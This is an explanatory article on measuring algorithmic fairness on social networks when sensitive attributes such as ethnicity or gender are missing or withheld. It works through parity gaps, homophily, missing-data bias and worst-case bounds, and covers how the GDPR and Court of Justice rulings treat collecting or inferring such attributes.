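# Fairness when sensitive attributes are missing or withheld: auditing, imputation and EU law on social-network data

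## What does a fairness check need to know about people?

A fairness audit measures whether an algorithm's results differ between groups of people, for instance whether a social network shows a job advertisement to men more often than to women. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as ethnicity, religion, gender or age, is called the sensitive attribute. If the results differ, developers may try debiasing, which means reducing the difference by changing the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs.

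A fairness audit is easy when the sensitive attribute is recorded for every person. In social-network data, it is often missing for many or all people, and auditors then use substitutes. A proxy is information, such as a surname or a postcode, that stands in for a sensitive attribute. Imputation means filling in a missing attribute with an estimate based on proxies or on what the person's friends disclose. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) shows with counterexamples that a system can be fair to the groups defined by a proxy and still be unfair to the real groups.

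### Two gaps

Two measures recur in research on social-network data. Write ŷ = 1 when a person gets the favourable result, and s for the person's group. The statistical parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get that result:

statistical parity gap = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = A) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = B) |

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, and runs a job advertisement. If 240 people in group A (40%) and 100 in group B (25%) see it, the gap is 15 percentage points. With more than two groups, *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) uses the largest difference between any two of them.

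Press reports often give the make-up of the audience instead of the parity gap. According to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, the campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements for mechanics on Facebook in six countries, and 91% of the people who saw them were men. In the example, the matching figure is 71%, since 240 of the 340 viewers belong to group A. To calculate a parity gap from an audience share, an auditor also has to know how many people in each group could have seen the advertisement but did not.

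Equal shares do not guarantee fair treatment. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) give several cases in which statistical parity holds but individuals are still treated blatantly unfairly. The platform in the example could close its gap by showing the advertisement to 60 more members of group B who have no use for the job. This would raise group B's share to 40% without making anybody better off. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out that if the groups actually differ in the outcome being predicted, parity rules out even a perfect prediction.

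Their alternative counts only the people who merit the favourable result (y = 1), such as borrowers who would repay a loan:

equal opportunity gap = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = A) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = B) |

Suppose that half of group A has the qualifications for the advertised job, but only a quarter of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 600 | 400 |
| Users who saw the advertisement | 240 (40%) | 100 (25%) |
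| Qualified users | 300 | 100 |
| Qualified users who saw it | 210 (70%) | 70 (70%) |

The equal opportunity gap is zero. Unqualified users in both groups also have the same 10% chance of seeing the advertisement, so the whole 15-point parity gap comes from the difference in qualifications. Whether that clears the platform of unfairness depends on why fewer people in group B qualify. If they had less access to training, then y already contains the effect of earlier unfair treatment, and the equal opportunity gap will not show it. Hardt, Price and Srebro acknowledge a limit of this kind, proving that no test based only on predictions, outcomes and group membership can distinguish certain situations that people might judge quite differently.

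With two groups, two outcomes and two possible decisions, both formulas can be computed from just eight counts. The auditor doesn't need people's names, but somebody has to know each person's group to do the counting.

### Ties between people

On a social network, a person's ties can reveal information about their group, as can their profile. Mathematically, the network is a graph in which people are nodes and the ties between them, such as friendships, are edges. People tend to have ties with others who share their attributes, a pattern sociologists call homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) defines it as contact between similar people at a higher rate than between dissimilar people. One simple measure, listed in *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025), is the share of each person's neighbours who are in the same group as that person, averaged over everyone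 in the network.

Part of that share comes from group size. If the 1,000 users made friends at random, about 60% of everyone's friends would be in group A, so members of A would have mostly A friends without preferring them. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, and they call any homophily beyond it inbreeding homophily. The excess can be large. In a US survey they cite, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named one of another race, which is less than a seventh of the mixing that random choice would produce.

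The strength of homophily depends on the attribute and the place. McPherson and colleagues rank race and ethnicity first in the United States, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender in roughly that order. *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?* (2026) reports nearly the reverse in school classes, with strong homophily by gender and only modest homophily by ethnicity. *Cross-Gender Social Ties around the World* (Bailey, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found homophily by gender nearly everywhere among 1.8 billion Facebook users, but its strength varied widely. In India, the average man has 34.5% as many women among his 200 closest ties as the average woman has; in Kenya, the figure is 82.8%. An auditor therefore can't assume how strong homophily is in a new network and has to measure it, which requires knowing the attributes of at least some users.

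A graph neural network predicts something about a person by combining their data with the data of the people connected to them, called neighbours. It starts with a list of numbers for each person, called a representation, which it draws from their profile. Each layer of the network aggregates the representations of a person's neighbours, for example by averaging them, and combines the result with the person's own representation to form a new one. This process is called message passing. After one layer, the representation reflects the person's neighbours, and after two layers, it also reflects the neighbours of those neighbours. A last step turns the final representation into a prediction, such as the chance that the person will click on an advertisement.

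Homophily can make groups easier to tell apart under this procedure. Suppose a number in the profile averages 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, but varies so much between individuals that it reveals little about anyone's group. Replace each person's number with the average over 25 friends. If 95% of ties stay inside a group, the group averages barely move, to 0.59 and 0.41, while the spread around them falls to about a fifth, provided that the friends' individual variations are independent. The groups are then much easier to tell apart. If half of everyone's friends came from each group, both averages would be 0.5.

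Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, measured how social ties affect fairness gaps in data from Pokec, a Slovak social network. They took users' region as the sensitive attribute and had models predict the field in which each user works. In one sample of 67,797 users, about 95% of ties joined people of the same region, compared with about 54% if ties were random. The statistical parity gap was 3.8 points for a model that used profiles alone and 9.9 points for a standard graph neural network. The equal opportunity gap rose from 2.2 to 9.1 points. When Dai and Wang gave an ordinary model a numerical summary of each user's position in the graph, both of its gaps fell between those of the other two models, so ties can widen a gap even without message passing.

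Using the graph also raised accuracy from 65.3% to 70.2%, and some of the wider parity gap could reflect real regional differences in work. Those differences do not explain the equal opportunity gap, which compares only people with the same correct label. Region is an extreme case, though, because people befriend those who live nearby. In a much smaller graph of 403 basketball players, the sensitive attribute was nationality and 73% of ties were within a group. The parity gap there rose from 6.0 to 7.9 points, an increase hardly larger than the variation between runs, but the equal opportunity gap nearly tripled.

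### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Hardt and colleagues reject fairness through unawareness, the approach of leaving the sensitive attribute out of a model's inputs, because other features contain "redundant encodings" of it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two examples for gender: the name on a résumé and a person's browsing history. Social networks have these and other proxies. Location can indicate ethnicity, interests can indicate age or religion, and a user's friends may have filled in a field that the user left blank. In *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that message passing brings group information back into a person's representation even when developers have removed the attribute from every profile.

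Deleting the obvious proxies as well may not make decisions fairer. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports experiments that removed gender and race from the data and, in one version, also the features that correlated strongly with them. A separate classifier could still predict the sensitive attribute well from what remained. The decisions became less accurate and no fairer. The researchers attributed the remaining discrimination to proxies with a nonlinear relation to the sensitive attribute, which a search for simple correlations misses.

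Deleting the group column also removes the means of checking for unfairness. An auditor of the 1,000 users can then see only that 340 of them (34%) saw the advertisement. Even an auditor who knows that group A has 600 users and group B has 400 can conclude almost nothing about the gap between their viewing rates. The total is consistent with no gap (204 viewers in A and 136 in B) or a gap of 85 percentage points (no viewers in A and 340 in B).

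Many debiasing methods also need the sensitive attribute. Hardt and colleagues correct a finished score by giving each group its own cut-off, so they need the attribute when a decision is made. Lu and colleagues use it only during training, but they need it for the people at both ends of a tie because their method weakens selected ties between members of the same group. A developer may therefore need to know many users' ethnicity to build a model that ignores it.

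### Where it matters

At least four kinds of decision on social networks raise the problem.

- Advertisements: the platform's choice of audience affects who hears of a job or a loan. Dwork and colleagues describe a tracking company that sorted web users into 66 groups, which a bank used to pick the credit card offer each visitor saw.
- Friend suggestions: software that scores pairs of users by the friends they share tends to give pairs from different groups lower scores, as Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *FairSNA*, illustrate with a Dutch school class of 26 pupils.
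- Ranking: the order of search results affects which people a recruiter looks at, the subject of *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*.
- Choosing whom to inform first: a health campaign on HIV or suicide prevention that relies on a few well-connected people to spread the word can, as Saxena and colleagues warn, miss minorities with few ties to them.

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by showing women mainly job ads for "typically female professions" (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, CNN, 2025). The institute classed this as indirect discrimination (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same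 conclusion about Facebook's system on 10 October 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

Gender is a comparatively easy case because many Facebook users state it, and Bailey and colleagues could rely on self-reported gender for their whole study. The auditors of LinkedIn's search had no self-reported data and had to infer both gender and race. Users often choose to leave their profiles incomplete. Dai and Wang cite a finding that only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their complete profiles public. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that some job applicants withhold their gender in fields where the other sex dominates, for fear of discrimination. It also cites the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which restricts the collection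 of data that reveal ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions. An auditor can measure discrimination only with data on who belongs to which group, but users may have good reason to withhold those data, and the law protects them because others could use them to discriminate.

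## Why are sensitive attributes missing, and what does that do to an audit?

An ethnicity field may be blank because the platform never asked, because the user skipped an optional question, or because the user later hid or deleted the answer. The platform may also have the answer but not share it with auditors. In that case, the platform could calculate any gap between ethnic groups exactly, but auditors could not do so without access to the data. When users choose whether to answer, those who do may differ from those who don't, so an audit of the answers can miss a real gap or show one that does not exist.

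### Platforms that do not ask

Most of what is known about access to sensitive attributes inside companies comes from two older interview studies. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people who build machine learning products and surveyed another 267. Many interviewees said their teams had at most coarse demographic data, such as the make-up of a region or an organisation. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 70% said tools for auditing without individual-level demographics would be at least "very" useful.

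*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 38 practitioners, most of them in the United States. Almost all companies that collected their own data had users' gender and age. Few had data on race, except in employment, healthcare and parts of finance. A product manager at a social media company said people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team assessed a product.

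The interviewees gave several reasons for not asking users for demographic data. Legal teams read the GDPR cautiously, even at American companies. Some companies feared that if they found discrimination and had no plan to correct it, the finding would be used against them in court. Users were also wary. When one social media company asked its users whether they would provide more demographic information to make search results more diverse, the consensus was no, because they worried about what the platform would then stop showing them. A consultant to platforms doubted that any company would interrupt millions of existing users with a pop-up about their gender identity.

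Even where the data exist, the people who need them may not see them. Andrus and colleagues heard of many outside auditors and consultants who had to make recommendations without access to any personal data. In some American financial institutions, a compliance team has special access to data on race and tests finished models for discrimination, but the engineers who build the models never see those data. Advertising platforms typically give outsiders only totals for an advertisement's audience.

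### What users disclose

Sensitive attributes can be missing even when a company asks for them. LinkedIn asks members for their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that the company has this information for about 6% of its US members. The figure was the same two years earlier, when Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) noted in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* that different types of members had different reasons for responding or not. Both papers conclude that results from the survey sample do not generalise to the rest of the membership.

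Users disclose some attributes publicly far more often than others. Farahbakhsh, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of publicly disclosed information in Facebook profiles*, collected 479,000 randomly selected profiles between March and June 2012. Gender was public on 53.5% of them, current city on 36.1% and birthday on only 2.9%. The researchers took the last figure to mean that users consider their age highly private. At the time, however, Facebook's default settings showed birthdays only to friends but made most other fields public. Part of the difference between gender and birthday may therefore reflect those defaults rather than users' preferences.

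Religion and political views were also visible only to friends by default. An outside auditor working from public profiles in 2012 would have had particular trouble seeing those two attributes, even for users who had entered them.

People who disclose one thing tend to disclose others. Among Facebook users with a public birthday, 56.2% also showed their current city, compared with 36.1% of all users. Users who disclose may also differ from others in how much they use the platform, which affects what it shows them. Some disclosed information is also false. Almost 0.5% of the users with a public birthday gave their age as 107, the highest that Facebook allowed.

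A missing value can also have more than one cause. Andrus and colleagues quote a social media employee whose company recorded gender as male, female, custom or unknown. "Unknown" covered both users who had never filled in the field and users who had explicitly declined to answer. The two groups could differ, and an auditor who treats them as one can't check whether they do.

### Three missingness mechanisms

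The missingness mechanism is the process that determines whose attribute is unknown. Statisticians distinguish three kinds. Here, r = 1 if the auditor knows a user's group, s is the group, and x is everything the platform records about all users, including whether they saw the advertisement.

- Completely random: P(r = 1 | x, s) = P(r = 1). Everyone has the same chance of being known. This would happen if a platform asked a randomly chosen tenth of its users about their ethnicity and all of them answered.
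- Dependent on observed data: P(r = 1 | x, s) = P(r = 1 | x). The chance varies, but only with things the platform has on record. Suppose a platform added a compulsory religion field to its sign-up form in 2020. Older accounts have no answer, but the platform knows when each account was opened.
- Dependent on the missing value itself: P(r = 1 | x, s) varies with s even among users whose recorded data are identical. Members of a religious minority might leave the religion field blank because they fear harassment.

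Missing data are usually classified as missing completely at random, missing at random or missing not at random. The term "missing at random" is confusing because such data can be missing systematically.

Several mechanisms can operate on one platform at once, and a user's position in the network may also influence whether they disclose. An auditor usually cannot tell from the data alone which mechanisms apply. To test whether disclosure depends on religion, for example, they would need to know the religion of the people who did not disclose it.

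### Auditing only the users who disclosed

The simplest response to missing attributes is to leave out everyone whose group is unknown. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) says this was common in fairness research, with studies reporting results as if the rows with missing data did not exist.

In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 40% of the 600 people in group A and 25% of the 400 in group B saw the job advertisement, a gap of 15 points. Now suppose half of group A disclose their group, regardless of whether they saw the advertisement. In group B, 80 of the 100 people who saw it disclose their group, but only 120 of the 300 who did not see it do so. This could happen if members of B fill in their profiles mainly when they are looking for work, which is also when the platform shows them job advertisements.

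| | Group A, disclosed | Group B, disclosed | Group unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the advertisement | 120 | 80 | 140 |
| Did not see it | 180 | 120 | 360 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Share who saw it | 40% | 40% | 28% |

Among users who disclosed the attribute, 40% of each group saw the advertisement. The gap no longer appears, although the platform treated the two groups as before.

A short formula shows where the error comes from:

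rate among disclosers = true rate × (share of the group's viewers who disclose ÷ share of the whole group who disclose)

In group A, 50% of viewers and 50% of the whole group disclose, so the rate stays at 40%. In group B, 80% of viewers disclose but only 50% of the whole group does, so the rate rises from 25% to 25% × 80/50 = 40%. The auditor therefore measures the statistical parity gap correctly as long as disclosure within each group is unrelated to the result being audited. This holds even if one group discloses far less often than the other. If only a tenth of group B disclosed, regardless of what they had seen, the auditor would find 10 viewers among 40 people, which is still 25%.

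Comparing disclosure rates between groups is not an adequate check, because in the example exactly half of each group disclose. An auditor can notice that 59% of all viewers disclosed, compared with 45% of non-viewers. That is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show whether the measured gap is too large or too small.

### Weighting the people who answered

Survey researchers often try to correct such a sample with weights. If 340 users saw the advertisement and 200 of them disclosed, each of those 200 counts as 1.7 people. Of the 660 who did not see it, 300 disclosed, and each of them counts as 2.2. More elaborate methods use all the recorded data to estimate each user's probability of disclosing, called a propensity score, and weight each user who disclosed by the inverse of that score.

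Whether this works depends on the mechanism. The table below shows the results of applying it to the 1,000 users under four patterns of disclosure. The true gap is 15 points in all four.

| Who discloses | Mechanism | Gap among disclosers | Gap after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everyone | Completely random | 15 | 15 |
| In both groups, 80% of viewers and 40% of others | Dependent on observed data | 17.1 | 15 |
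| Half of A and a tenth of B, whatever they saw | Dependent on the missing value | 15 | 14 |
| Half of A; in B, 80% of viewers and 40% of others | Dependent on the missing value | 0 | 0 |

Weighting corrects the error in the second row, introduces a small one in the third and leaves the one in the fourth unchanged. The error in the fourth row is also hard to detect, because the weighted sample matches the true group sizes of 600 people in A and 400 in B, and 34% of each group appear to have seen the advertisement.

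LinkedIn considered weighting its voluntary survey but decided against it. Osoba and colleagues write that the corrected estimates got the direction of bias right, but that its size was difficult to estimate. The company would also have had to build a new propensity model for each AI system it wanted to test.

Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, estimated the difference between two groups in a model's prediction error using only complete cases, meaning people with no missing data. They proved an upper limit on how far this estimate can be from the true value. The limit has two parts. The first measures how much the weighted complete cases differ from the whole population, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. The second is sampling error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of complete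 cases and depends most on the smaller group. If the weights are exactly right, the first part disappears and the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. Equal weights are exactly right if data are missing completely at random.

The guarantee is loose in practice. In a simulation with 50,000 people in each group before any data went missing, the true difference was about 0.13, but the theorem only bounded it between 0 and 0.25.

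Zhang and Long also deleted values from real data and measured the resulting error. One dataset contained records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. The table gives the average error in the estimated gap between men and women, in percentage points.

| Mechanism | No weights | True weights | Weights from logistic regression |
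|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Dependent on observed data | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Dependent on the missing values | 5.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

Estimated weights hardly helped when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself. Poor weights could be much worse than none. When data were missing according to observed features, weights from a support vector machine, another common method, produced an average error of 46.5 points. The error also grew as the numbers of men and women became more unequal, which is a concern for audits of small minorities.

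These experiments deleted features and outcomes and kept everyone's gender. They therefore support the general point about selecting complete cases, but their figures do not predict how large the error will be when the sensitive attribute is missing.

### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who does not want to assume any mechanism can still work out which gaps are possible. In the example, the group is unknown for 140 people who saw the advertisement and 360 who did not. To make the gap in favour of A as large as possible, assign all 140 viewers to A and all 360 others to B:

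(120 + 140) / (300 + 140) − 80 / (200 + 360) = 59.1% − 14.3% = +44.8 points

The opposite assignment gives the other extreme:

120 / (300 + 360) − (80 + 140) / (200 + 140) = 18.2% − 64.7% = −46.5 points

The true gap must lie between −46.5 and +44.8 points. Both extremes are unlikely, but each is consistent with the disclosed data.

Now suppose the auditor also knows that the platform has 600 users in A and 400 in B. Then 300 of the unknown users must belong to A and 200 to B. Let v be the number of the 140 unknown viewers who are in A. The gap becomes

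(120 + v) / 600 − (220 − v) / 400 = v / 240 − 0.35

Since v can be anything from 0 to 140, the gap lies between −35 and +23.3 points. Knowing the two totals narrows the range from 91 points to 58 without revealing any individual's group. It is still unclear which group is at a disadvantage, because the gap changes sign when v is 84. The true value of v in the example is 120.

If the platform also reported that 240 of its 340 viewers belong to A, the auditor could calculate both viewing rates and the exact difference between them, 15 points. A platform that holds the attributes can therefore make an audit possible without handing over anybody's record. If it does not hold them, separate outside datasets can sometimes narrow the range of possible differences, as *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) shows.

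The totals have to describe the people being audited, though. One of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees worked on educational software and knew the demographics of whole schools, but in some schools only the gifted or the remedial pupils used the product, and the team might have had no way to check this. Census figures for a city have the same problem when only some of its residents use a social network.

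The bounds also become nearly useless when few people disclose their group. If group sizes are known, the width of the bounds is the number of viewers whose group is unknown divided by 240. If only 6% of the 1,000 users disclosed, as at LinkedIn, and did so at random, the group of about 320 viewers would be unknown and the bounds would be 133 points wide. If nobody disclosed, they would be 142 points wide.

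### Published audits with missing data

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit by sex and race. The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, suggests discrimination. For the 1,000 users, the ratio among disclosers would be 1, but the true ratio is 25/40, or 0.63.

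In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find under this law. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, data were missing for more than half. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) describes one audit that covered 10 million applications and left out almost 40 million others because the applicant's race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues also found that one auditor declared tools had "passed" even when data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

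Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds for each group separately. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *k* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, then

k / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (k + x) / (a + x)

Gerchick and colleagues divided these limits by the reported rate of the most selected group. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but 70% of those with calculable bounds might have been below 0.8 if enough of the unknown applicants belonged to the group concerned. They consider it unlikely that all missing applicants come from one group. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographics as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. For very small groups, such as Native Hawaiians, even a little missing data made almost any ratio possible.

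### What an audit report should state

New York's law already requires auditors to publish the number of people whose category is unknown. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) proposes a longer list of items to report for audits that compare several debiasing methods and recommend one.

| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Methods compared | Every method the audit could have recommended |
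| Rule for choosing | The criterion, the accuracy loss allowed and how ties are broken |
| Identical methods | Which methods make the same predictions with the available data |
| Rerun baseline | How often the result changes in a rerun with complete data |
| Available data | How many people have a known group and how many do not |
| Missingness mechanism | Whether the loss is random or depends on the group, and who is missing |
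| Combined groups | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex together |
| Worst-off group | Accuracy for that group, next to accuracy for everyone |
| Identity of that group | Which group is worst off and how often this changes between runs |

Tomar tested the list on US census survey data with four prediction tasks, such as predicting income. Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels from five candidate methods, and the recommended method changed in 37.3% of the comparisons. This is not clear evidence of damage from missing labels, because the recommendation changed in 53.8% of cases when Tomar reran the audit with complete labels and a different random seed. The reruns also drew a different sample of people, so the comparison probably overstates how much of the instability is due to chance alone.

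With no labels at all, the figure rose to 60.2%. Much of this came from duplicates, because several methods do nothing without group labels and so produced identical models under different names. Counting each set of identical models once reduced the figure to 43.7%.

The entries on the worst-off group also help keep an audit from presenting a narrower gap between groups as an improvement when accuracy has fallen. Hardt and colleagues' technique, one of the five methods, gives each group its own cut-off. It narrowed the gaps, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-off combination of race and sex.

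Tomar's reassuring result about missing labels may not hold for audits that rely on people who chose to disclose. The experiments hid labels from the debiasing methods but used all of them to measure the gaps, so they tested only how missing data affect the choice of method. A rerun baseline would not expose the error in the 1,000-user example, because the same users would disclose in every run and the measured gap would always be zero.

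Stating the mechanism would help there, but an auditor can seldom establish it. A reader can calculate worst-case bounds without it if the report contains the right counts. If the report gives only the total number of users whose group is unknown, here 500, group B's viewing rate could be anywhere from 80/700 (11%) to 580/700 (83%). If the report adds that 140 of those 500 saw the advertisement, the range narrows to between 14% and 65%. Neither New York's law nor Tomar's list explicitly includes that second number, although the platform or employer always has it.

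## Does the GDPR let a platform collect or infer sensitive attributes?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since May 2018. A platform may record or infer its users' gender and age if it has an ordinary legal basis and uses no more data than it needs. Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation belong to the special categories of data, which a platform may not process unless an exception applies. None of the GDPR's own exceptions fits a routine fairness audit well. Judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, suggest that the ban also covers inferring a user's ethnicity.

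An auditor has to work through four questions.

1. Do the data relate to an identifiable person? If not, the GDPR does not apply.
2. Do they belong to a special category? If so, Article 9 prohibits processing them unless one of its exceptions applies.
3. Is there a legal basis under Article 6? All processing of personal data needs one, even when an exception lifts the ban in Article 9.
4. Does the processing respect the general principles in Article 5, such as purpose limitation and data minimisation?

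### What the ban covers

Article 9(1) bans processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Processing" includes collecting, storing, combining and calculating, so the ban applies even if the platform never shows the data to anyone.

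The GDPR's list of special categories overlaps only partly with EU equality law. Van Bekkum (2024) points out in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that the equality directives protect six characteristics, four of which are also special categories.

| Characteristic | Protected by EU equality directives | Special category in the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
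| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Gender | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Political opinions | No | Yes |
| Trade union membership | No | Yes |

### Gender and age

Legitimate interest is the most likely of the six legal bases in Article 6 for a gender or age audit. The platform must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and users' interests must not outweigh it. Checking whether a job advertisement reaches women less often than men could meet this test if the platform tells users about the check and lets them object.

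Purpose limitation means data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. A platform that asked for dates of birth to keep young children off the service might later want to compare how often older and younger users see job advertisements. The GDPR treats statistical purposes as compatible with the original one if suitable safeguards exist, which helps an auditor who needs only group totals. This rule is less helpful to a developer who wants to feed age into the model that decides what each user sees.

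Under data minimisation, the auditor should use age bands if exact birthdays are unnecessary. The principle also limits what a platform may demand from users. In Case C-394/23, *Mousse* (2025), the Court considered a French railway company that made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". It held that the company did not need the answer to sell a ticket, and that the risk of discrimination based on gender identity could outweigh the company's interest in personalised messages. An audit is a stronger reason to ask than politeness, but a platform that made the question compulsory would still have to explain why a voluntary survey would not be enough.

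Gender data can also fall under Article 9, because a user's gender combined with that of a partner named on the profile can reveal the user's sexual orientation.

### Exceptions an auditor might use

Explicit consent is the most obvious exception. Users must give it freely, for a specific purpose, and be able to withdraw it at any time. Van Bekkum notes that organisations often cannot obtain valid consent. For example, a job applicant may agree to state their ethnicity because they fear that refusing would hurt their chances, so the consent is not free. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) likewise suggests that recruiters will rarely meet the conditions for processing special category data.

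Social networks raise a similar problem because users may have no alternative network. In Case C-252/21, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that a network's dominant position does not rule out valid consent, but is an important factor in judging whether consent was free. Users must be able to refuse processing that the service does not require and still use the network. An optional question about ethnicity could satisfy this condition, but the auditor would have answers only from users who chose to respond. Consent is even less useful for imputation, because the platform would have to ask people who skipped the question for permission to infer their ethnicity.

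A second exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which may include a religion stated on a profile open to the whole internet. In the *Meta* case, the Court required an explicit choice to make the information available to an unlimited number of people, for example through privacy settings that the user selected with full knowledge of the facts. A default setting is therefore weak evidence of that choice, which matters for data such as Facebook profiles from 2012, when most fields were public unless users changed the settings.

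The exception also applies only to what the person concerned has made public. If 20 of a user's friends publicly state that they are Muslim, an auditor may be able to use those 20 statements, but the user has not made their own religion public. The exception could therefore cover some of the data a developer uses to train an imputation model, but not the model's estimates for users who have not made the attribute public.

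Article 9(2)(g) allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, and fighting discrimination could qualify. But a platform can't rely on this exception without an EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim, respects the essence of data protection and contains specific safeguards. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that permitted the use of special category data for debiasing AI systems. Article 4a of the AI Act is now such a law at EU level.

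The exception for scientific research and statistics also needs a basis in EU or national law. German law, for instance, lets researchers process special category data without consent if the research requires it and the interest in it substantially outweighs the interests of the people concerned. This could help a university study discrimination on a social network, but a company's routine testing of its own product probably does not count as research. The GDPR's preamble also excludes using statistical results to support measures or decisions about a particular person. This exception might therefore let an auditor measure a gap between groups, but a developer could not use the same records to change what individual users see.

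Someone already in a legal dispute can rely on another exception, for establishing or defending legal claims, but it is of little use for finding out whether there are grounds for a claim.

### Is a guess special category data?

A guess about an identifiable person can be personal data, since the Court of Justice held in Case C-434/16, *Nowak* (2017), that the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. Whether a guess about someone's ethnicity also belongs to a special category under Article 9 is a harder question. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) described a minimal interpretation of the GDPR's rules on profiling, in which the rules would apply only when an algorithm directly uses explicitly sensitive data. The Court has since read Article 9 much more broadly.

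Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian ethics authority that published officials' declarations of private interests online. The declarations named the official's spouse or partner, and readers could often deduce the official's sexual orientation from the name. The Court held that publishing data that can indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as processing special category data, because otherwise the protection would lose much of its effect. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin but to data "concerning" sexual orientation, and the Court did not accept that this difference should exclude indirect disclosure.

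*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* extended this reasoning to a social network. Meta collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked them to their Facebook accounts. A visit to a political party's site or a gay dating app can reveal something that Article 9 protects. The Court held that the ban applies if the data can reveal such information, even if the information is wrong and the company was not looking for it. It added that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

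Case C-21/23, *Lindenapotheke* (2024), concerned whether medicine orders count as health data when the inference about the customer's health is uncertain. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, including products that need no prescription. A customer might buy them for somebody else or keep them at home just in case. The Court's Advocate General, who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges decide, thought the conclusions one could draw from the orders were too hypothetical to make them health data. The Court disagreed, holding it sufficient that the medicines were intended for the customer with a certain degree of probability.

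Case C-446/21, *Schrems v Meta* (2024), came closest to addressing imputation from friends, but the Court did not rule on that method. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had not stated his sexual orientation on Facebook but received advertisements aimed at gay men. An analysis done for him showed that his orientation could be inferred from his list of friends. The Court held that a remark he made about his orientation at a public panel discussion did not allow Meta to process other data on the subject, even if the remark had made his orientation public. It also held that data minimisation prevents a network from using all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data.

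### Uncertain guesses, proxies and group totals

Under these judgments, a platform very likely processes special category data when it labels an individual user with an ethnicity inferred from friends or a surname. The label is deduced, as in the Lithuanian case, and under *Meta* it doesn't matter if the label is wrong. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, had reached a similar view in its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users. It counts placing users in a category such as a religious group as processing special category data.

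The law is less clear when the platform stores a probability instead of a label, because the Court has not said how probable a conclusion must be. Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 10% of users. If a model gives one user a 90% chance of belonging to it, that is a strong inference about that person. A 10% estimate for another user adds nothing to what the auditor already knew from the group's overall size. A cautious auditor would treat all the scores as special category data, although one could argue that the 10% score reveals nothing and that Article 9 should not cover it. The platform would have to run the model on every user to find out which scores are uninformative, and it would be doing so to sort people by ethnicity.

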